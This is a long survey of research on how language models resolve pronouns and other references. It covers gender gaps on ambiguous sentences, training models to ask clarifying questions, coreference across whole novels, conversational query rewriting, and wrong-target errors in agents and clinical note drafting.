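The names and pronouns in each AmbiCoref sentence are either all female or all male, so Shore and colleagues could compare accuracy by gender. The table shows accuracy on the clear sentences with the crowd workers' instructions.

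| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 52% |

These figures count an answer as right only if the model answered that the pronoun "definitely" referred to the intended person. The gap may mean that the models linked "she" to the wrong woman more often, that they were less confident about women, or both. Either would affect users, but only a wrong link would put a false statement about someone into a summary.

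Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested how models choose pronouns rather than how they interpret them. They gave five open models 360 sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a mechanic calls to inform a customer that ___ has completed the repair, and the model must choose "he" or "she" for the mechanic. In four of the five models, the choice correlated with how feminine people consider the role.

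Kumar and colleagues then added a preceding sentence that used "her" or "his" for the customer. The customer's pronoun gives no information about the mechanic, but after "her" for the customer, the models were more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic. The correlations with stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and in most models the customer's pronoun predicted the choice better than any other feature the researchers measured. Simple repetition did not fully explain the effect. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the choice depended on the earlier pronoun in a way that a uniform tendency to copy it could not produce.

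The study had no human comparison, and its models were small, with at most about 20 billion parameters. Its results suggest that these models do not always keep information about two people separate, which is necessary for resolving "she" in a text about Marta and Ines. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the same interference leads to wrong answers about a text.

### Plural pronouns and the effect of asking directly

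How well a model notices ambiguity also depends on the question. Dang and colleagues tested this with sentences like the one about the engineer, the engine and the boxcar. In a matching sentence the engineer *detaches* the engine instead of attaching it, so there is no longer a train for "it" to mean. There were 44 such pairs, and the main questions went to two small open models, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

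- **List every possible referent of "it".** Aya consistently named only one of the two parts. Qwen named both in half of the cases. Both rarely mentioned the joined object.
- **Choose the referent from a list.** One option was "any of the above objects", which is the best answer if the pronoun is ambiguous. The models almost never chose it and usually chose the first object.
- **Can "it" refer to the train?** Both said yes about 60% of the time after "attached". Aya said yes about as often after "detached". In one case it agreed that "it" could mean a car after a worker had removed the suspension from the chassis.
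- **Is "it" ambiguous?** Both models said yes every time.

The apparently perfect detection in the last result could come from counting objects, since the ambiguous sentences had two and the clear ones had one. Counting could also explain why the models correctly called "it" unambiguous in 98% of the clear sentences, such as one about a chef who prepares a dish and serves it. AmbiCoref is harder because its clear sentences also contain two candidates.

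The models did resemble people in favouring "they" more after a sentence about a waiter and a waitress in a restaurant than after one about a waiter and a customer, presumably because the waiter and waitress are more likely to act together. Dang and colleagues did not put their direct questions to people, who may also overlook the train. The researchers expect that larger models may do better.

The gap between noticing ambiguity when asked and mentioning it unprompted also appears outside pronouns. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 general questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has several answers because there are several films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked only to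 answer the questions, the models almost always did so, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages improved the answers but made clarifying questions even rarer. Models may therefore be less likely to point out that a question is unclear when the user pastes in a document.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are old models by late 2026, but Shore and colleagues also ran two of their prompts on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. With the plain instruction to say "ambiguous" where appropriate, o3 answered 42% of the clear sentences correctly and identified 73% of the ambiguous ones. With the question about having enough context, it scored 36% and 84%. GPT-4o did slightly better overall with the same prompts, so reasoning before answering did not remove the trade-off.

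Nobody appears to have repeated the AmbiCoref test on models from 2026. The closest study, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), collected 174 real uses of "they" and its other forms from Reddit. The task was to decide whether each referred to a group, to one specific person ("Judith Butler defended their stance") or to nobody in particular ("any expert worth their salt"). Kimi K3, an open model from 2026, got 94.5% right with web search available. The majority vote of the human annotators with a background in English got 86.2%. Only one of the 73 participants beat the model, with 95.7%.

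Newer models are thus very good at interpreting "they" when there is a right answer. But Hartmann left out fully ambiguous cases, so the result does not show whether the models notice ambiguity.

Some of the comments required the model to notice that something was missing. In one, the writer is discouraged by "them" posting on social media while ignoring an email, and only an earlier comment in the thread shows that "them" refers to a single artist. Hartmann gave GPT-5 links to the threads and told it to use them sparingly. It opened the thread for only 14 of the 34 comments that needed it. Without that instruction, it opened 28 of the 34, but also 78 threads it did not need. On the comments that depended on the thread, both versions were less accurate than GPT-5 with no access to the threads. The AmbiCoref results show a similar trade-off, although here the choice was whether to look something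 up.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other strong models became markedly less accurate at web research as the ambiguity in a task grew more complex. They tended to follow a plausible but wrong line of search without asking the user what was meant. The tasks did not concern pronouns, and those with more complex ambiguity may also have been harder for other reasons.

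### Training a model to ask

If the trade-off comes from training, different training might reduce it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for asking useful questions at the right time. One example is a question about a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model can ask which year the user means, and a second model, given the intended question, plays the user.

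Besides a reward for the final answer, the model received a reward for each question it asked:

> gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

A fixed copy of the model calculated these probabilities. A clarifying question that brought out the missing year would have a high gain, and a vague one would have a gain near zero. The model also earned 0.3 for asking for clarification when the original question was ambiguous and lost 0.3 for failing to ask. When the original question was clear, the model lost 0.3 for asking and got nothing extra for answering directly.

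On a set of questions about financial tables, prompting alone did not teach the model when to ask for clarification. With one prompt it asked every time, and with another it asked on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After training, it asked on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers were far more accurate.

The remaining 26% is a large problem because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about six in ten of the trained model's clarifying questions were unnecessary.

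Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, studied references more directly, using shopping dialogues in which a customer might ask about "that jacket" in a room full of jackets. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, and one question would settle the matter, the expected scores are

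> answer now: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
>
> ask first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Asking is better whenever *p* is below 0.95. In the *Wall Street Journal* sentences, the subject was the antecedent 64% of the time. A model that was 64% sure of its guess would expect 0.28 points for answering and 0.9 for asking. A user who found questions more annoying would set a larger penalty for asking, which would lower the threshold.

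Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B asked no questions in 74% of the ambiguous cases but asked something in 52% of the clear ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as adding an item to the cart, and few were attempts to clarify. Its average score was 0.49, below the 0.58 it would have scored by never asking. Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained it to imitate a program that always chose the best move. It then asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and its score rose to 0.94. A version that kept this model fixed and trained only a small component to choose between asking and answering did about equally well.

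The perfect separation of clear and ambiguous cases is less impressive than it looks, because the model received a list of the objects the customer could mean. The list had one item in clear cases, so the model only had to ask when it saw more than one. In a document about Marta and Ines, it would first have to work out that "she" could refer to either woman, which proved difficult in the AmbiCoref tests.

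The customer in these dialogues also knows which jacket they mean. Someone who pastes in a document and asks who left for Lisbon usually does not know the answer, and may not have written the document, so asking them to clarify would not help. The model needs to say that the text could mean either woman, but neither training method rewarded that response.

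## Controlled tests and corpora with antecedents far back

The AmbiCoref sentences kept both candidates within a few words of the pronoun, so they could not show the effect of distance.

In the cleanest experiment on distance, Zhang and colleagues gave five open models (GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-24B) texts that psychologists wrote to study human readers. The first set has 16 texts from 1987, each in four versions. The antecedent came an average of either 5.6 or 15.2 sentences before the anaphor, and the text's title either drew attention to the antecedent or did not.

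Zhang and colleagues took two measurements. One was surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* for a word to which the model gives probability *p*. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has 6. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so researchers use surprisal as a stand-in for reading time. Zhang and colleagues averaged it over the tokens of the anaphor, then rescaled it within each text:

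> rescaled surprisal = (surprisal − lowest of the four versions) / (highest − lowest)

If the four versions had surprisals of 4, 5, 6 and 8 bits, the rescaled values would be 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Surprisals of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.4 would give the same values. The results therefore show the direction of an effect but not its size in bits.

For the other measurement, the model read the text and then answered a question about the antecedent. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the correct answer.

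Surprisal was generally higher when the antecedent was further back, and lower when the title drew attention to it. In every model except Mistral-24B, the largest of the five, it was lowest for the near antecedent with a helpful title and highest for the distant one without. Distance affected the models' answers less. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-24B got almost every question right in every version, and only GPT-2-XL, the oldest and smallest model, showed the full human pattern. A distance of 15 sentences, perhaps half a page, made the anaphor less predictable for Llama but did not make it answer wrongly. Surprisal measures how well a model predicted the words of the anaphor, not whether it found the antecedent.

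A second experiment varied how far the characters travelled and how much time passed in the story. Its 19 texts kept about 15 sentences between anaphor and antecedent, so the amount of text cannot explain the differences in surprisal. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B again showed the human pattern, with the highest surprisal after a long trip to a distant place. The effects on the answers were weak.

The third experiment tested competition from similar objects, such as the desk in the story about the mechanic's metal chair. A less typical piece of furniture, such as a shelf, should compete less. None of the five models showed this pattern in surprisal. Only Llama showed it in its answers, and its accuracy was low in all four versions. Zhang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a model's preference for recent text can imitate the effect of distance, whereas its design has no explicit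 mechanism for competition between similar memories. But models can confuse neighbouring items in long lists, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, so the effect may be missing only in these texts.

These results are tentative. Zhang and colleagues used only 16 or 19 texts per experiment, ran no statistical tests, and tested models that are small by the standards of late 2026. The longest distances were also far shorter than the forty pages in the contract example.

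### Distances in books

Coreference collections have traditionally used short texts because annotating long ones is slow. *BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) compares several collections with its own, which covers whole novels. The last column gives the average distance between any two mentions of the same entity.

| Collection | Average length of a text (tokens) | Average distance between mentions (tokens) |
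|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 467 | 140 |
| LitBank | 2,105 | 480 |
| MovieCoref (screenplays) | 22,423 | 7,672 |
| BookCoref, annotated by hand | 76,419 | 34,880 |
| BookCoref, annotated automatically | 216,626 | 73,432 |

These distances overstate how far back a reader has to look, because a main character may appear in every paragraph. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (Bourgois and Poibeau, 2025) measured the distance to the nearest earlier mention of the same character in three full-length French novels, counting the mentions of all characters in between. For 95% of pronouns, that distance was at most seven mentions. For 95% of names and descriptions, it was at most about 270, and for the most distant 1% it was over 1,700.

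Three-quarters of the mentions in these novels were pronouns, so most references had a nearby antecedent. A link across many chapters usually connects two names or descriptions, such as "Ralph" and "Sir Ralph Brown", or two mentions of "the contract" in the forty-page example.

### Why scores fall with length

Bourgois and Poibeau combined their three novels with 28 shorter French texts, for an average length of about 18,000 tokens. To test the effect of length, they cut the texts into samples of equal size and ran their system on each sample separately. The table shows the results when the system had to find the mentions itself.

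| Length of sample (tokens) | MUC | B³ | CEAF-e | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,578 | 88.3 | 68.8 | 47.2 | 68.1 |
| 37,000 | 92.8 | 52.4 | 32.9 | 59.3 |
| 76,000 | 95.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 60.0 |

Much of the loss happened at the shorter lengths. The rows for longer lengths are based on few texts, since only the three novels have more than 37,000 tokens and only two of them have more than 76,000.

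MUC, which counts links, rose with text length, while B³, which is based on whole clusters, fell sharply. One wrong link can produce this combination in a long text. If a system gets every link right for a character with 1,000 mentions except one in the middle, it splits the character into two clusters of 500. MUC would then be above 0.99, B³ 0.67 and CEAF-e 0.44, for an average of 0.70. At the same error rate, most clusters in short passages would be intact.

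Some of the fall in CoNLL F1 therefore comes from errors adding up over a long chain, even if each link is as reliable as before. If a user asks who "he" is, a model with this one broken link could still correctly identify him in almost any sentence, but its summary of the character's whole story might leave out half of it.

The same combination of a high MUC and a much lower B³ appears in English. On the three hand-annotated novels in BookCoref, Longdoc, a system for long documents, scored 67.0, with a MUC of 93.5 and a B³ of 62.4. Maverick, the dedicated system that beat Llama on pronouns from ordinary text, scored 61.0.

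Lack of suitable training data is part of the problem. Martinelli and colleagues produced training data for 50 books automatically, starting from a list of each book's characters:

1. A program linked names and descriptions in the text to the characters on the list.
2. A small language model, Qwen2 7B, checked each link and removed those it judged wrong.
3. Maverick added the pronouns and remaining mentions, working through the book in windows of up to 1,500 words.
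4. It then expanded the clusters again over groups of windows.

Training on these books raised the scores of existing systems on full books by up to 20 points, but the systems still did worse on books than on shorter texts.

Human annotators also disagree. When two people annotated the same 5,000-token samples from the French novels, their agreement was 86.4 on the CoNLL scale. They differed mainly over long chains and plural references, so a score of 100 is not a realistic target.

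### Linking the names first

The French system scores each pronoun against the 30 mentions before it, and each name or description against the previous 300. These limits can break a chain when a character disappears for several chapters. Bourgois and Poibeau repaired these breaks with a step that needs no further training.

The system first compares names that occur near each other. If it classifies "Sir Ralph Brown" and "Raphael" as the same person wherever it compares them, it links all mentions with those names throughout the novel, however far apart they are. It also uses evidence that two names belong to different people. For example, the phrase "Ralph and Mr. Delmare" is a strong sign that these are two men, so the system avoids merging them later. It makes its most confident links first, instead of working through the book from beginning to end.

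When the mentions were marked in advance, this step raised the average CoNLL F1 from 72.6 to 74.3. It made little difference on texts shorter than 2,000 tokens but added up to 3 points on longer ones. B³ rose by 5 to 10 points on texts of more than 20,000 tokens, as one would expect if the step mainly rejoined broken chains. MUC fell by 0.2 points overall.

The gain was limited because most errors had another cause. Before this step, the system chose the wrong antecedent for 12% of mentions. The right antecedent was beyond the search limit in about one in six of these cases. In the rest, it was within the limit, but the system usually chose a different mention.

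The method also depends on names that identify people. If a document calls two different contracts "the contract", linking matching expressions across the whole text would merge them.

Bourgois and Poibeau also measured how coreference errors affect a practical task, identifying each character's gender. Rules based on words such as "Mrs" and a list of first names found the gender for 47% of the mentions of women, and 99% of their female labels were right. When the system applied each cluster's majority gender to all of its mentions, coverage rose to 93%, but only 90% of the female labels were right. Clustering errors therefore made the labels less accurate, but the gain in coverage was much larger.

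### Entity range in the 2026 shared task

Novák and colleagues, the organisers of the 2026 shared task, looked for a similar decline across languages. They define the range of an entity as the number of words between its first and last mentions. They describe each corpus by the 95th percentile of these ranges, which only 5% of its entities exceed. This varies from 82 words in the Latin corpus to 11,583 in the French LitBank texts.

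They then scored each test document separately, ordered them by range, and averaged the scores over a moving window of 50,000 tokens. CorPipe, the overall winner, and LatticeNLP held up well as the range increased, while the other systems got noticeably worse. UWB, which relied mainly on the same language model as LatticeNLP and had nearly the same overall score, fell by about 15 points on the documents with the longest ranges.

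Scores on five literary and historical corpora show where UWB fell behind:

| Corpus | 95th percentile of range (words) | CorPipeEnsemble | LatticeNLP | UWB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English LitBank | 1,939 | 85.3 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| English FantasyCoref | 2,087 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| French Democrat | 7,440 | 73.4 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| Dutch OpenBoek | 8,708 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 66.1 |
| French LitBank | 11,583 | 82.5 | 80.2 | 60.5 |

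Distance may not be the direct cause. To save computation, the UWB team processed the three corpora with the longest ranges, along with the Latin one, through a moving window instead of its normal method. Antoine Bourgois, who wrote the study of French novels with Poibeau, built LatticeNLP, which also worked in pieces, six sentences at a time, with an input limit of 3,072 tokens. Its results show that a system can follow entities across a long text without reading all of it at once if it carries the clusters forward accurately.

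Some systems also produced entity ranges that were too long, and others produced ranges that were too short. In the test portion of the French LitBank corpus, the annotated entities had a 95th-percentile range of 4,435 words. UWB's entities had a range of 9,370, which suggests that it merged different characters. Those from CorPipe and LatticeNLP had much shorter ranges, which suggests broken chains. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest with 3,575 but scored only 46.7 on the corpus, which is possible because a cluster can have the right range and still contain the wrong mentions.

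Novák and colleagues warn that documents with long ranges also contain many short-range entities, and that language, genre and annotation rules affect the scores too. They tried to design a score for long-range entities alone but gave up, because it would have counted a whole entity as missing if the system's version fell slightly short of the cut-off.

### Separating distance from competition

A longer text usually mentions more people and changes topic more often, so a lower score on long texts does not show that distance is the cause. *LongtoNotes* (Shridhar, Monath and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to study length more directly. Annotators of OntoNotes had split long documents into parts and treated each part as a separate text. For *LongtoNotes*, people reconnected the coreference clusters across the parts, which raised the average length of broadcast conversations from 511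 tokens to 4,071.

A system trained on OntoNotes scored 78.9 on documents of up to 2,000 tokens and 65.1 on longer ones. It scored 73.6 on documents with up to 40 entities and 68.4 on those with more. The effects of length and entity count are hard to separate, because long documents tend to have more entities and Shridhar and colleagues did not compare documents of equal length with different numbers of entities. Genre also complicates the comparison, since news reports were short while conversations and magazine articles were long. Raising the number of candidate antecedents from 10 to 50 added only 0.6 points, so the limit on candidates explains little of the loss.

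A more direct approach is to score pairs of mentions by the distance between them, regardless of document length. Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, did this on OntoNotes with a version of B³ that counts only pairs within a given distance range. Scores were highest for mentions 16 to 32 tokens apart and fell at greater distances. Versions of Longformer, a network designed for long texts, did no better on distant mentions when they could attend to more of the document, and their scores fell more with distance than those of versions limited to short pieces.

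In LongtoNotes, by contrast, Shridhar and colleagues found that a Longformer system did significantly better on the reconnected documents when it could read 4,096 tokens at once instead of 384. On OntoNotes, the two settings performed similarly. The average OntoNotes text has fewer than 500 tokens, so a longer window can add little. Both studies used networks that predate current language models, so their results are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would handle the same distances.

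Competition between candidates has a clearer effect in a multiple-choice test. Manikantan, Tapaswi and colleagues (2025), in *IdentifyMe*, took passages from LitBank and FantasyCoref, marked one pronoun or description in each, and asked models whom or what it referred to. The options were the frequently mentioned entities in the passage and "None of the Above". In 10% of the questions, the list left out the right entity, so "None of the Above" was correct.

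To make the questions difficult, they removed pronouns with few competing entities nearby and descriptions that closely resembled the entity's name. They also favoured mentions far from other mentions of the same entity. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 1,200 test questions.

| Model | Descriptions | Pronouns | Right entity listed | Right entity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 79 | 83 | 73 |
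| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78 | 70 | 79 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 59 | 63 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 54 | 59 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 51 | 57 | 2 |

Random guessing would score about 8%. The three stronger models did worse on pronouns than on descriptions, which give more information about the person. The last column resembles a test of missing antecedents, but the person was missing only from the answer list and still appeared in the passage. The two small open models almost always picked someone from the list anyway. GPT-4o mini appears equally good at both kinds of question partly because it often chose "None of the Above", including in 174 of the 1,080 questions where the right entity was on the list.

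The selection made the test harder. GPT-4o mini scored 63% on the difficult mentions in a development set and about 71% on a random sample. GPT-4o scored 81% and 84%, respectively. Because the selection combined distance with competition, the scores don't show how much each factor added to the difficulty.

GPT-4o resolved 91% of the descriptions from LitBank but only 79% of those from FantasyCoref, although the LitBank passages were slightly longer on average (2,000 words against 1,700). Manikantan and colleagues suggest that FantasyCoref's fairy tales were harder because their characters have similar descriptions, such as "the eldest princess" and "the youngest princess". The two sources also differ in style, so the comparison is not controlled.

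Some errors involved no distance. In one passage about an opera, GPT-4o took "his artless victim" to mean the singer whom "his" referred to, not the woman he was pursuing on stage. Nearly half of its errors on mentions that overlapped with another were of this kind.

Two people who answered 50 of the questions, all from FantasyCoref, scored 92% and 94%. GPT-4o scored 70% on the same questions. The sample is small, but a gap of more than 20 points is unlikely to be chance. Unlike the long books used to test dedicated systems, these passages run to only a few pages and fit easily into any current model's input.

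### Whole novels and newer models

Tests of reference on long texts have lagged behind the models. GPT-4o, the strongest model in *IdentifyMe*, came out in 2024. *NovelCR* (Tong and Wang, 2025) is a larger collection in English and Chinese. More than 80% of its linked pairs span at least three sentences, though three sentences is still short compared with a chapter. Tong and Wang found a large gap between the best systems and people.

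*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on entire novels, which averaged more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese, though its questions were general and not specifically about reference. Most of the models struggled with the length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Giving a model the full novel could produce much better results than retrieving a few passages with a simple search. One possible reason is that a retrieved passage may contain "she" without the name, as in the earlier example about Marie Curie. The overall scores do not separate this from other ways a search can fail, such as returning the wrong chapter.

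General tests of long texts can also understate how hard it is to find information in a sentence that uses an anaphor. A common design hides a sentence in a long document and asks about it. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *NOLIMA* that models can often find the sentence through words it shares with the question, and they built a test that removes most of this overlap. The sentence "The firm had sent it in March" likewise lacks the word "contract", so a model asked about the contract has to connect "it" to the contract before it can use the sentence.

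A test can isolate the effect of a pronoun by keeping the length and the facts the same and changing only the wording. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) comes close to this design. It uses long texts made up of many short biographies and includes a standard task, a paraphrased task and a pronoun task. The models range from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and the newest is GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. Running the same three tasks on the models of late 2026 would show whether pronouns still make long texts more difficult.

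## Usage data, and experiments that replace pronouns with names

Researchers choose the references in a controlled test, so its results do not show how often people use such references when they ask a machine questions. Collections of linked questions give a first count of these references.

*CAsT 2019* (2020) describes 80 conversations of about ten questions each, which the organisers wrote for the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations. In one, the user asks for a description of Uranus and then uses "it" or "its" in each of the next six questions. After a request about Neptune, "it" means Neptune, and the last two questions ask about "these two planets" and "either of them". The organisers also rewrote every question to make sense on its own, which took them five to ten minutes per conversation. Searches with these rewrites scored 35% higher, in relative terms,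 than the best automatic system.

The organisers put those pronouns in deliberately. In QuAC, an older collection, crowd workers asked questions about a section of a Wikipedia article after seeing only its titles, and a partner answered from the text. Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber, in *Can You Unpack That?*, found pronouns in 53.9% of QuAC questions. They had crowd workers rewrite about 40,000 of the questions so that each made sense without the conversation, and released the result as CANARD. For example, "How long did he stay there?" was rewritten to ask how long Cito Gaston stayed at the Jays, a baseball team. More than ten proper names had appeared earlier in that conversation.

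Elgohary and colleagues estimate that confusion between pronouns could be a problem in about a quarter of the data, because in 27.8% of it the conversation so far mixes pronouns such as "she" and "his". This is a rough guide to ambiguity, since a conversation about two women that used only "she" would not count as mixed, although it would be harder to follow than one about a woman and a man.

QReCC, a larger collection, includes the QuAC conversations and adds others. In *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting* (Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2020), the researchers compared each of its 80,000 questions with a human rewrite and sorted them by the change needed:

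| Change | Share | Original question | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words | 52% | Does it help in reducing stress? | Does Yoga help in reducing stress? |
| Add words | 38% | What are some of the main types? | the same, with "of Yoga" at the end |
| None | 9% | What are common poses in Kundalini Yoga? | the same |
| Remove words | 1% | Can you tell me about the C++ language mentioned? | the same, without "mentioned" |

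The ten words that annotators replaced most often were all pronouns. The second row matters almost as much, because "the main types" contains no pronoun but still can't be understood without context. The share in that row is partly a result of the design, since Anantha and colleagues asked annotators to write follow-up questions with missing words. The high share of pronouns may also be partly due to QuAC, where every conversation stays on one Wikipedia article.

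### Messages in real chats

People use chatbots for much more than questions about one article. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and ShareLM. A language model classified 36.4% of the users' messages as largely self-contained. The other 64% relied on earlier parts of the conversation, compared with roughly 90% in QReCC.

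Messages can depend on earlier ones in many ways besides pronouns. In one conversation, a user who had asked for references writes "The second one is not working", which makes sense only alongside the assistant's list. In another, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asks for a different method "instead". *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted WildChat messages by purpose. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 31% retried a request that the assistant had already answered. A second try nearly always depends on the first, whatever its wording.

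Neither count measures how often the dependence caused trouble. The largest study of trouble is *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, which covers 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's analysis tool labelled the conversations and, to protect privacy, gave the researchers only grouped results. The tool found *friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations.

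| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| The model | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| Both, as one failure led to another | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Almost all of the user's share (18.8 of the 19.4 points) came from saying too little. The last row covers conversations in which the user said too little and the model then misread the request. Underspecified requests were therefore a factor in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations.

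The study's labels do not separate unclear pronouns from other omissions in a request, such as a missing deadline, file or intended reader. Shao and colleagues never saw the conversations, so they could not count pronouns afterwards. One common way users recovered was to paste in code, text or linked material that the model could not see, as someone would have to do after asking "Is it still valid?" about a document on their own screen. The study does not report how many of these users had first referred to the missing material with a pronoun.

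The labels are also uncertain. The team compared Claude Haiku 4.5's labels with their own on ten conversations for each question. Agreement began at 56%, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten, so the final figure is weak evidence of accuracy on others. A misread pronoun that nobody noticed would probably not be labeled as friction.

### Acting on the wrong thing

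A wrong reference does more damage when an assistant can send messages or change files. In an example from *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), an assistant told to "email Alex about the launch" may correctly choose the email tool and still write to the wrong Alex, about the wrong launch, or in the wrong thread. The paper distinguishes these failures from choosing the wrong tool, and argues that many real harms are of this kind, such as editing the wrong file or updating the wrong customer's record.

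Many of these failures are closer to entity linking than to anaphora, because "Alex" is a name and the launch may not be mentioned anywhere in the conversation. *ReIn* (2026), a paper on how assistants recover from errors, defines a category that does fit anaphora, in which the user says "this" or "that" without a clear antecedent and the assistant handles the wrong service or item. The definition is evidence that developers expect this, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

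Unclear wording does not cause all wrong targets. In a test from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an OpenAI model had to submit a filtered bibliography. It had looked up the right identifier, `cites_filtered_v3`, but submitted `cset_filtered_61`, and the test environment blocked the action. The related review's identifier was `rev_cutoff_61`, so the model may have combined the two identifiers. Replacing "the bibliography" with its full name would not have prevented this, because the model already had the name.

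The clearest documented cases of wrong attribution come from medicine, where software listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe correcting wrong pronouns and statements credited to the wrong speaker. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy that took place when a nurse came in about a different patient.

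Much of this probably starts before any pronoun comes up. The software must first identify who is speaking. According to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, a mistake at this step can turn a doctor's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. If a patient's wife says "I had a transplant" and the software labels her voice as the patient's, it resolves "I" to the wrong person. The review notes that the draft may still read naturally, which makes the error hard to spot.

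### How a passage loses its antecedent

These cases show that wrong references happen, but a wrong answer can have several causes at once. Experiments provide stronger evidence by changing the references and keeping the question the same. Many test retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches before it answers. A program cuts each document into passages, scores every passage against the question, and gives the model only the highest-scoring few.

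Suppose the cut falls between the two sentences of the running example, so that one passage ends with the sentence about Marta, Ines and Lisbon and the next begins "The firm had sent it in March." A user asks, "When did the firm send the contract?" The second passage contains the answer but not the word "contract". A search that matches words may rank another passage higher, such as one describing how the firm usually sends contracts. Search by meaning, which compares vectors for the question and the passage, may do the same because "it" contributes little to the passage's vector.

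The search might find the right passage anyway, perhaps because "firm" and "March" are rare in the collection. The model would then read that the firm had sent "it" in March, without an antecedent for "it". If another selected passage mentions a lease, the model may answer that the firm sent the lease in March.

Replacing "it" with "the contract" fixes both problems, but only if the program does this before splitting the document into passages. After the split, the passage no longer contains the information needed to tell what "it" refers to.

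### Rewriting the question

A question can lose its antecedent in the same way. If a user discussing a film asks "When was it released?", a search engine that receives only those words has almost nothing to search for. A *query rewriter* turns the message into a question that makes sense without the rest of the conversation.

Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*. They searched with BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The test questions came from QReCC and from TopiOCQA, where conversations change topic more often. Results are scored by mean reciprocal rank, in which a question earns 1 if the first correct passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table gives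 the average multiplied by 100.

| Query sent to the search engine | TopiOCQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message, unchanged | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| One rewrite by Qwen3-4B, with instructions only | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| One rewrite by Qwen3-32B, with instructions only | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Up to five steps by Qwen3-32B, with instructions only | 21.6 | 41.3 |
| One rewrite by Qwen3-4B after training | 34.3 | 56.3 |
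| Up to five steps by Qwen3-4B after training | 41.4 | 57.2 |

In the multi-step versions, the model writes a query, sees the top five passages, and then decides whether to write another. It can resolve the references, rephrase the question, or invent a short passage that might answer it, since an invented answer often shares words with a real one. During training, the model received between 1 and 2 points if the right passage ranked in the top ten, between 0 and 1 if it ranked from 11 to 100, and nothing if it ranked lower.

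Resolving pronouns accounts for only part of the rise from 2.1 to 41.4. Qwen3-32B can probably work out what most of these pronouns refer to, yet a single rewrite from it scored far below one from the much smaller trained model. Training taught the smaller model which words improve the search results, and an invented passage adds words that no pronoun stood for.

An older comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of pronouns alone. Anantha and colleagues rewrote QReCC questions with the 2018 coreference system by Lee, He and Zettlemoyer, then searched Google with those rewrites and with human ones. The top ten results overlapped by 56%. The best of the trained rewriters reached 83%, and the results for rewrites by two different people overlapped by 87%. A coreference system can replace "it" with "Yoga", but it can't add "of Yoga" to a question about the main types, and more than a third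 of the questions need that kind of addition.

All of these scores describe searches, and a better search is useful only if the model then gives a better answer.

### Rewriting the document

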